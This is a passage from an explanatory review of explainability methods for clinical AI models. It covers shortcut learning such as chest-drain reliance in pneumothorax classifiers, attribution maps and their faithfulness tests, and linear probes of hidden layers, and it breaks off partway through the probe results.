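# Explainability methods for inspecting the internal representations of clinical AI models

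## What a clinical model learns and what it means to look inside it

Explainability methods for clinical AI are techniques for finding out which properties of a scan, heart trace or patient record a predictive model has learned to respond to, and which of those decide its output. Most of these models are neural networks. Their developers choose the architecture and training data, but nobody writes the rules the network uses to separate sick patients from healthy ones. These rules exist only as millions of numerical settings. Such models are already on the market. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, describes radiology as the leading field among devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Few of these devices have been tested in trials, and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient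 outcomes*, found only three whose evaluation covered outcomes such as death or readmission. The case for a device therefore tends to rest on its accuracy on stored data, which a model can achieve for bad reasons.

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is the standard example. It occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it is visible on a chest X-ray. Clinicians commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Patients often have further X-rays after the diagnosis, while the drain is in place, so the tube and the label "pneumothorax" tend to appear together in a hospital archive. A network trained on that archive can score well by detecting the tube.

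*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed how large the effect can be. The team examined a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, trained on data from NIH-CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The cases without a drain matter more clinically, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

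The gap does not quite prove that the network relied on the tube, because collapses that need a drain may also be larger and so easier to detect. But the pattern also appeared in a different public collection, CheXpert. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained new models on it and obtained an AUROC of 0.85 when every pneumothorax in the test set had a drain and 0.77 when none had. The pattern can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant difference in pneumothorax AUROC between male and female patients, which was no longer significant once both groups had the same share of drains.

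Not every model fails this way. Jarrel Seah, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that a more comprehensively trained network reached 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and maintained its performance in every subgroup they tested. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes reducing the influence of tubes by marking the disease in the training images.

### From an image to a score

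An X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies a patch of pixels by a set of weights and adds up the products, and the sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A simple operation, such as setting negative sums to zero, then gives an activation, which is the number that one unit of the network outputs for one input. The second layer does the same with the first layer's activations, and so on through dozens of layers, so later units can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of drains mainly in the later layers of one model, which seems to fit this picture. A layer's internal representation of an image is the pattern of activations it produces for that image.

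Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a network as two parts that meet at whichever layer one wants to study. A feature extractor turns the input x into a list of activations a(x), and a classifier head turns that list into a prediction. At the last layer the head is often just a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · a(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

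Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training runs labelled images through the network, compares each score with the label, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not distinguish a weight that reduces the error by tracking the disease from one that does so by tracking the treatment.

For example, suppose the last layer had a constant of −2 and only two units, one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, with a weight of 1, and one that responds to a drain, with a weight of 2.

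| Patient | Lung-edge activation | Drain activation | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Untreated pneumothorax | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Treated pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The patient whose lung has recovered scores higher than the one in danger.

A feature is any property of the input that a model's internals respond to. A concept is a feature that a human can name, such as a chest drain or an irregular border on a mole. Unlike the example, real networks seldom have one unit for each concept. Pahde and colleagues point out that several units may respond to the same concept and that a single unit may respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore often look for a concept direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units that represents the concept.

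A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Many shortcuts are artefacts, traces of how the data were collected. In collections of skin photographs, for instance, plasters occur mostly beside benign lesions, so a melanoma classifier can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is benign. Other artefacts, such as a slight colour shift between two scanners, have no specific location in the image.

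### Kinds of clinical model

Image classifiers work on images such as X-rays, skin and retinal photographs, and tissue slides, and they supply most of the examples in the explainability literature. ECG models take the electrical trace of the heartbeat. One predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, from traces recorded while the rhythm is normal. Models of health records take ages, diagnoses and laboratory values. Some are still ordinary regression equations, such as one that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma after bowel cancer surgery (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

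Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their radiology reports, and represent both in a shared numerical space. A user can then classify an X-ray without training the model further by checking whether its representation is closer to that of the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings". *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models this way. Five did better on images with drains than on images without, so learning from written reports had not removed the problem. Finally, language models process and produce clinical text. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that contain generative AI.

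Many newer systems are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They often do this by adding a small new head to an unchanged feature extractor, so whatever the extractor learned carries over to every product that uses it.

### What performance figures measure

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 100 positive and 100 negative patients, there are 10,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the model ranks correctly. In the table above, the untreated patient and the patient with the re-expanded lung form one wrongly ordered pair. If such pairs are rare in the test set, they barely lower the AUROC, so a model can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly on the patients who matter most.

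AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would appear to need no advanced surgery. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which requires that about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk have the disease. A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. For example, two of the vision-language models that Sourget and colleagues tested, MedCLIP and CheXzero, ranked images acceptably even though they gave every image a probability near 0.5.

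An external test evaluates the model on data from a hospital or other source not used in training. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert models on NIH-CXR14, AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on test sets where half the pneumothorax cases had chest drains. The drop suggests a problem but does not identify its cause. A good result would not have ruled out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut can work at both sources. Doctors at both treated pneumothorax with drains, and on the new data the models still scored 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. The researchers could measure this difference only because someone had thought to label drains. Looking inside a model is partly an attempt to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

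### Encoded, used, acceptable

An inspection may show that a layer of a pneumothorax classifier carries information about chest drains. That finding does not establish whether the classifier's prediction depends on this information or, if it does, whether clinicians should object.

A layer encodes a property if one can recover the property from its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict the property. Probes often succeed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers took models for pneumothorax and several other conditions, kept each feature extractor fixed, and trained a new head to predict the patient's age, sex or race. The layer just before the output held substantial information about all three, although the models were built to detect disease.

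This does not show that the disease prediction depends on age, sex or race. If the invented network had a third unit that tracked the patient's sex perfectly but had a weight of zero, a probe would recover sex without error, yet the unit would not change any score. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that real networks can also carry such unused information, left over from earlier processing. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to establish that a model uses the information it encodes.

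Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing the prediction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient characteristics in six foundation models, using X-rays from about 60,000 patients. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear equation could predict from it, retrained the head that detects findings such as pneumonia, and recorded the loss in AUROC. Sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic (a probe reached 0.942), but removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest loss for any characteristic. The main predictor of the loss was how closely a characteristic was associated with the finding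 in the patient population. Because the method removes only linear traces, it can show only that a linear head does not use a characteristic. A small neural network could still recover sex from the altered activations with an AUROC of 0.97.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers networks that count objects in pictures, a non-medical task simple enough to analyze in detail. The researchers swapped activations between images and checked whether the count changed. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but those activations no longer influenced the answer. In middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes could extract little from them. A model may therefore use information that a probe fails to find.

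Whether a model's use of an attribute such as age is acceptable is a medical question, and the same measurement can support opposite answers. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc at the back of the eye. If a glaucoma model gets worse when researchers erase age from its activations, it may have been using the shortcut of flagging old-looking eyes. Or the signs of ageing and glaucoma may overlap, so that erasing age also removed real signs of disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each patient with a healthy person of similar age, so that age no longer predicts the diagnosis, and then repeating the erasure. On PAPILA, a set of 420 eyes, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC of three models by 0.03 to 0.09 before matching. Among the matched pairs it caused no drop,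 which points to a shortcut. There were only 79 pairs, but the test did detect overlap when Sharma planted it in other, larger datasets.

Statistics of this kind cannot establish whether a model is acceptable, because that depends on what the model is for. A classifier that detects chest drains is dangerous if it is used to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, but it might do little harm if a researcher uses it to count pneumothorax cases in an archive.

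### Kinds of explanation

Intrinsically interpretable models need no separate explanation method because their structure shows the quantities they use to compute a prediction. In a short regression equation, such as the one for stoma risk, anyone can read how much each laboratory value adds to the result. Some image models achieve something similar by scoring named concepts first and computing the diagnosis from those scores. A post-hoc method explains a model after training and plays no part in its design. It suits the many networks that already exist, but its explanation comes from a separate calculation about the model's own and can be wrong.

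Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation matches what a doctor would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the FDA, gives the example of a flawed classifier that uses information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background is faithful, even though it would look absurd to a doctor. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more worrying. If it highlights the lung when the model's score comes from a chest drain, a radiologist would have no reason to question it.

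Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction. The most common form is the attribution map, which divides the prediction into scores for the parts of the input and usually appears as a coloured overlay on the image. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by collecting the images that most strongly activate a given unit so that a person can see what they have in common. For the drain classifier, an attribution map for a treated patient may highlight the drain and reveal the shortcut. When the model misses an untreated patient, the map has no drain to highlight, even though the drain's absence is the reason for the low score. Finding that reason would require comparing many patients, or adding a drain to the image and running the model again.

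## Attribution maps: which parts of the input a prediction used

An attribution map gives each part of the input, such as a pixel of an X-ray, a share of the model's score, called that part's relevance. Researchers have defined relevance in several ways, which can produce different values for the same prediction. A map therefore means little to a reader who does not know which definition it uses.

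In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is one part of it (a pixel, one moment of an ECG or one laboratory value), and S(x) is the model's score, usually taken before the final step that converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

### Five definitions of relevance

The input gradient is the simplest definition:

Rᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient for an input value xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ changes while the rest of the input stays fixed. Software computes it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score rises with the evidence x until it reaches a ceiling of 1, so S = min(1, x). For a patient with x = 2, the gradient is 0, even though the evidence is the only reason for the score.

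Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, and moving from it to x in small steps:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the ceiling example with b = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so R = 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. The relevances always add up to S(x) − S(b), a property that researchers call completeness. They also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and gets no relevance, however the network uses it. This is a problem for pneumothorax, because the escaped air looks dark on an X-ray.

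Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the activations still form a grid that corresponds to places in the image. The layer has many channels, each holding the responses of one filter across the grid. Grad-CAM weights each channel Aₖ by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds up the weighted channels and discards negative values:

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v)

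R(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the map for an X-ray 320 pixels wide was a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The paper also explains that in a network such as DenseNet-121, which averages each channel and then takes a weighted sum, the map breaks the score down by location. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the cells add up to the score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence lies but does not independently check whether the evidence is good.

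Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is an activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j. Practical versions add a small number ε to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero, and use different rules for different types of layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that in one common type of network without constant terms, the ε version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

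Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(T) be the score when only the parts in a set T are present. The relevance of part i is the amount it adds to v, averaged over every order in which the n parts could arrive:

Rᵢ = Σ over all T without i of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T plus i) − v(T)]

SHAP is a family of methods for estimating these values. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models that have no gradients, such as collections of decision trees. To measure the effect of a laboratory value, SHAP has to treat it as absent, but a model usually cannot run with a value missing. SHAP commonly fills the gap with values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no real patient would have. The number of sets doubles with each added part, so twenty variables give about a million sets, and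 exact calculation over the pixels of an X-ray is impossible. Chapagai and colleagues used an approximation based on gradients, with 50 other X-rays as the background and 100 samples for each explanation.

| Method | What it needs | Images | ECGs | Tabular records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Access to gradients | One value per pixel | One value per lead and moment | One value per numerical variable |
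| Integrated gradients | Gradients, a baseline and repeated passes | Baseline often black | Baseline can be a flat trace | Baseline can be an average patient |
| Grad-CAM | A layer arranged in space or time | Coarse map | Coarse map along the trace | Usually unsuitable, as columns have no spatial order |
| LRP | All weights and activations, and a rule for each layer | One value per pixel | One value per lead and moment | One value per variable, in a neural network |
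| SHAP | Model outputs, background data and many runs | Groups of pixels, or an approximation | Segments of the trace, or measurements taken from it | One value per variable |

SHAP suits tabular records best, and averaging the size of its values over many patients also ranks the variables for the whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies on early heart failure without symptoms, found that SHAP was by far the most common method, while Grad-CAM appeared mainly in the imaging studies. The ECG models mostly used measurements that software had extracted from the trace, so their explanations assigned relevance to named quantities rather than to moments in the heartbeat.

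### An example in which the methods disagree

Suppose a pneumothorax model computes its score as the larger of two quantities, the evidence for a lung edge and the evidence for a chest drain:

S = max(lung edge, drain)

For one patient, the lung edge has a value of 1 and the drain 0.8, so the score is 1. Both have a baseline of zero.

The gradient is 1 for the lung edge and 0 for the drain, because a small change in the drain evidence doesn't change the maximum. Integrated gradients increases both values from zero together, with the lung edge at t and the drain at 0.8t. The lung edge is larger whenever t > 0, so the gradients stay at 1 and 0. Multiplying each value's total change by its gradient gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the lung edge and 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the drain.

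LRP can give the same result. A network can compute the maximum of two positive numbers by adding two units, one equal to the lung edge minus the drain (or zero, if that is negative) and the other equal to the drain. For this patient, the units have the values 0.2 and 0.8. Working backwards, LRP splits the 0.2 in proportion to what each input contributed, giving +1 to the lung edge and −0.8 to the drain. It assigns all of the 0.8 to the drain, so the totals are 1 for the lung edge and 0 for the drain.

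Shapley values require the score for every combination of evidence:

| Evidence present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Lung edge only | 1 |
| Drain only | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 |

If the lung edge is included first, it adds 1 and the drain then adds nothing. If the drain is included first, it adds 0.8 and the lung edge adds the remaining 0.2. The average contributions over the two orders are (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 for the lung edge and (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4 for the drain.

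Both answers are correct by their own definitions, and both satisfy completeness, since 1 + 0 and 0.6 + 0.4 each equal the score. If the lung edge disappeared, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.8, so a patient whose lung had re-expanded with the drain still in place would continue to get a high score. Someone who reads "drain: 0" will probably miss this and conclude that the model ignores drains. The Shapley values show that the drain matters, but its 0.4 is not the score the model would give without the lung edge. Finding that score, 0.8, requires running the model with the lung edge removed.

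Attribution maps also disagree in practice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns against settling disagreements by choosing the map that matches clinical intuition, because this defeats the purpose of checking the model. It advises clinicians to consult validation data and to raise large discrepancies with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team.

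### Early tests of faithfulness

The best-known test comes from Adebayo and colleagues. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output, until nothing learned remained, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks. The images showed everyday objects, handwritten digits and clothing.

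The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the relevances became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of the object remained visible because the method multiplies by the input, so an observer could have mistaken a map from a randomized network for a real explanation.

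Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test and three others to saliency maps for chest X-rays. They trained networks on one dataset for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863), and made maps with eight methods. To measure localisation, they treated each pixel's relevance as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the area marked by radiologists. They scored these predictions with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a map highlights more of the marked area and less outside it.

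| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all marked areas in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Most methods did no better than a baseline that used the average marked area for every patient. Only XRAI, a method related to integrated gradients that works with regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. The other two tests compared maps from separately trained networks, one using networks of the same design and the other using networks of different designs. No method passed all the tests.

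Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test in this study, but it had failed in 2018. The difference may be partly due to the threshold for passing. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its map from a random network was no more similar to the original than two different patients' maps were to each other. Adebayo and colleagues set no such threshold and compared several measures of similarity. Even Grad-CAM's maps had stayed close to the originals on one of these, the structural similarity index that Arun's team later used, so whether a method passes depends on how similarity is measured.

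In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared attribution maps with radiologists' annotations. They used seven attribution methods to locate ten findings with networks trained on CheXpert. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of the findings in the test images, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how well humans agree. The team measured the overlap between outlines and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's highest point, or the single point chosen by a radiologist, fell inside the reference outline.

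Grad-CAM did best among the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 27% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% worse. Small and irregular findings were the hardest, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid. But Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and on consolidation, where the air spaces fill with fluid or other material.

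The networks detected support devices, a category that includes tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Someone checking whether a model used a chest drain could easily have seen a map that highlighted another part of the image.

### Tests from 2026

Newer studies confirm the gap with radiologists and add tests that do not depend on outlines. On 520 findings from Saporta's benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues obtained a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Both networks nevertheless passed the randomisation test, so passing it evidently does not make a map accurate about location. Putting random weights in the last layer alone reduced the correlation between the old and new maps to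 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer.

The same study tested whether a strange-looking map is a sign that a prediction is wrong. For each finding the model reported, the researchers measured how concentrated the attribution was on the chest, compared with an even spread over the whole image, and checked whether this separated correct reports from false alarms. At the training hospital, the DenseNet's concentration measure had an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance, while the model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the AUROCs were 0.618 for concentration and 0.685 for confidence. Adding concentration to a confidence-based detector never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. Concentration probably helps so little because confident false alarms also come from strong evidence in the chest. However, the measure is crude, since a map centred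 on a drain would score well.

Chapagai's team also computed maps with SHAP and with LIME, which hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple equation to the resulting scores. For the DenseNet, the concentration of attribution in Grad-CAM maps correlated fairly well with that in SHAP maps (0.66 to 0.79), but the concentration in LIME maps correlated only weakly with either.

A more direct test of faithfulness is deletion, in which the researcher removes parts of the image in order of relevance and records how fast the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when parts are removed in random order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applies this test to a transformer for breast MRI and finds that the result depends on how the parts are removed. It summarises each run by the average confidence during removal,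 where lower is better.

| How the parts were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Excluded from the network's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 |

None of the six methods did clearly better than chance when parts of the image were painted black. This is probably because large black patches make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever parts they cover. When the parts were excluded from the calculation instead, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random order. A test with black patches alone would therefore have rejected a method that works reasonably well on this model. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57 over three classes, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better classifiers.

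For models that produce text about images, the evidence is worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and measured how far the model's answer shifted. They compared these shifts with maps of attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different patches. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted patches were, if anything, slightly less important than the others. Integrated gradients did no better. In another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was positive, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so the image had little influence for a map to explain.

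Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as a control, and Grad-CAM passed their localisation tests on both. On the DenseNet it also passed an insertion test, which is deletion in reverse, but the margins were small. Restoring patches in Grad-CAM's order gave an average score of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for random order, and only 21% of the attribution fell inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as for the best MedGemma map. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods on large vision-language models and found none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, both popular for classifiers, performed poorly.

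### Criteria for assessing an explanation

Developers often skip such tests. Of the 20 heart failure studies that Salih and colleagues reviewed, ten did not evaluate their explanations at all, and seven only checked whether they were plausible by comparing them with the medical literature. The other three used quantitative tests or altered the input.

The group at the FDA whose distinction between plausibility and faithfulness appeared earlier has proposed a standard procedure. Lago and colleagues set out four criteria for explanations in medical imaging devices, to be assessed in this order:

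1. Consistency: similar inputs should give similar explanations. The assessor adds noise, rotates the image or changes the radiation dose, and measures how much the map changes.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should match expert knowledge. The assessor measures the overlap with lesions that radiologists have marked.
3. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness: the explanation should match what the model computes. Suitable tests include randomising the weights, deleting parts of the input, and applying the method to a simple model whose rules are already known.
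4. Usefulness: clinicians should work better or faster with the explanation than without it.

Usefulness comes last because it is the only criterion that requires a study with clinicians, and methods that fail an earlier criterion are not tested for it. The team demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, for which they knew the exact position of every lesion. Maps changed noticeably with radiation dose and rotation even where the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM, which switches off channels one at a time and records the effect on the score, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the activations without reference to any particular diagnosis.

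The framework is a proposal, not FDA policy, and it sets no pass marks, so developers have to justify their own for each device. It also lists plausibility before fidelity, which creates a problem if a developer applies the criteria as successive filters. A faithful map of a model that relies on chest drains will overlap poorly with the lung edges that radiologists mark. That map fails on plausibility before anyone measures its fidelity, and the developer loses the most informative explanation. Lago and colleagues do say that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation, and it would be safer to treat low plausibility as a reason to investigate the model.

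### Where but not what

Even a perfectly faithful map shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that location mattered. In a treated pneumothorax, the drain can lie beside the lung edge, and one cell of a Grad-CAM map may cover both. On a photograph of a mole, relevance over the lesion could reflect its colour, border or texture. Two glaucoma models, one that detects disease and one that detects only old age, could produce the same map of the optic disc. If a model relied on a colour shift between scanners, relevance would spread over the whole image and highlight no particular feature.

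The limit is weaker for health records, where each variable already has a name. High relevance for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, tells the reader which variable mattered, but not how the model combines it with age or medication. ECGs fall in between. A map can mark the T wave, the part of the trace where the heart muscle recovers between beats, without showing whether the wave's height, width or timing affected the prediction.

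One reply from defenders of attribution maps is that tests against radiologists' outlines can penalise a map for the model's faults. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation can mean a good method is exposing a bad model, a bad method is misrepresenting a good model, or both are bad, and that the score cannot distinguish these cases. Arun and colleagues likewise concede that a chest drain may lie largely outside the marked area, so a map that correctly showed the model relying on the drain would score lower. The objection is sound, but it does not help someone who wants to use the maps, because if nobody can tell whether the map or the model is at fault, the map cannot confirm that the model is sound. The objection also does not apply to deletion and occlusion tests, which do not use outlines.

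*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, so the failures of guided backpropagation do not extend to attribution in general. This supports keeping integrated gradients as a candidate, but it does not show that they are faithful, because a method can respond to the weights and still mislead. In the example with the maximum, integrated gradients would change if the weights changed, yet they attribute none of the prediction to the drain.

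Attribution maps are easiest to defend when they are used for a modest purpose. The review for radiologists describes explanations as tools for oversight, not as proof that a prediction is right. A developer can treat a strange map as a hint and test it by altering the image, and can also cluster thousands of maps to find recurring patterns. A wrong hint wastes some of the developer's time, whereas a radiologist who relies on a wrong map may misjudge a patient. If the aim is only to show clinicians where a disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it.

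LRP can also assign relevance to hidden units, since it passes through every hidden layer on its way back to the pixels and a researcher can stop it at any of them. In the invented network with one unit for the lung edge and one for the drain, the lung-edge unit contributes 1 to the weighted sum for the treated patient and the drain unit contributes 2. Relevance at that layer identifies the drain as the shortcut more clearly than any map of the X-ray could. This works only because the example specifies what each unit responds to, which someone would first have to find out in a real network.

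## Testing what hidden layers encode

A researcher can test whether a layer carries information about chest drains without working out what each of its units does. They collect X-rays with and without drains, record the activations these produce in the layer and look for a consistent difference. Probes and concept directions both work this way, so they can detect only concepts that someone has already named and labelled.

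### Linear probes

Training a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Freeze the finished model, so that its weights can no longer change.
2. Run labelled images through it and save the activations a(x) at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from those activations.
4. Score the classifier on patients it has not seen.

The classifier usually has the same form as the simple disease head described earlier, p = σ(v · a(x) + c), but with weights learned for a different label. A high AUROC therefore shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can predict the label. Researchers keep the probe simple because a deep network trained on the same activations might compute the label from weak signals, and its success would reveal less about the layer.

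The score also needs to be compared with that of a probe trained on activations from a network that never trained on medical images. That probe may score just as well, in which case the result reflects information in the images and shows little about what the clinical model learned from them.

### Shortcuts at different depths

Attaching probes to many layers shows where in a network a prediction becomes possible. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used this method to study shortcuts they had planted in chest X-rays from CheXpert. They added an artefact to every pneumothorax image and no others. The diffuse artefact was faint random noise across the whole image, which imitated differences between scanners. The localised artefact was a small square, in a fixed or random place,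 which imitated a hospital tag or treatment device.

The team trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on each altered collection and another on the clean images. The probes predicted pneumothorax, not the artefact, and the team compared their confidence, which is the distance of the output p from 0.5:

confidence = average of |p − 0.5|

The networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than the one trained on clean images. The difference was extreme in the earliest layers when the shortcut was noise, but became large only in the later layers when squares were used. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a low-level feature that needs very little processing, whereas a network has to build up the representation of a square.

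Because the researchers had planted the artefacts themselves, they could also measure how much the networks used them. In the test images, the artefact was equally common among sick and healthy patients. The networks trained with noise or the fixed square found every pneumothorax in images with the artefact and none in images without it.

Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to shortcuts that occur naturally in hospital data. They froze the image encoder of MedCLIP, one of the vision-language models that Sourget and colleagues had tested. The encoder is a ResNet-50, and they attached a probe to each of its 16 building blocks and a seventeenth to the averaged activations at the end. They trained this set of probes once for pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, and once each for pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on PadChest, a collection of 160,861 X-rays from a hospital in Alicante.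 The PadChest images came from two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics (IDC).

| Task | All test images | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH-CXR14 | 0.839 | 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 0.905 | 0.917 IDC, 0.893 Philips |
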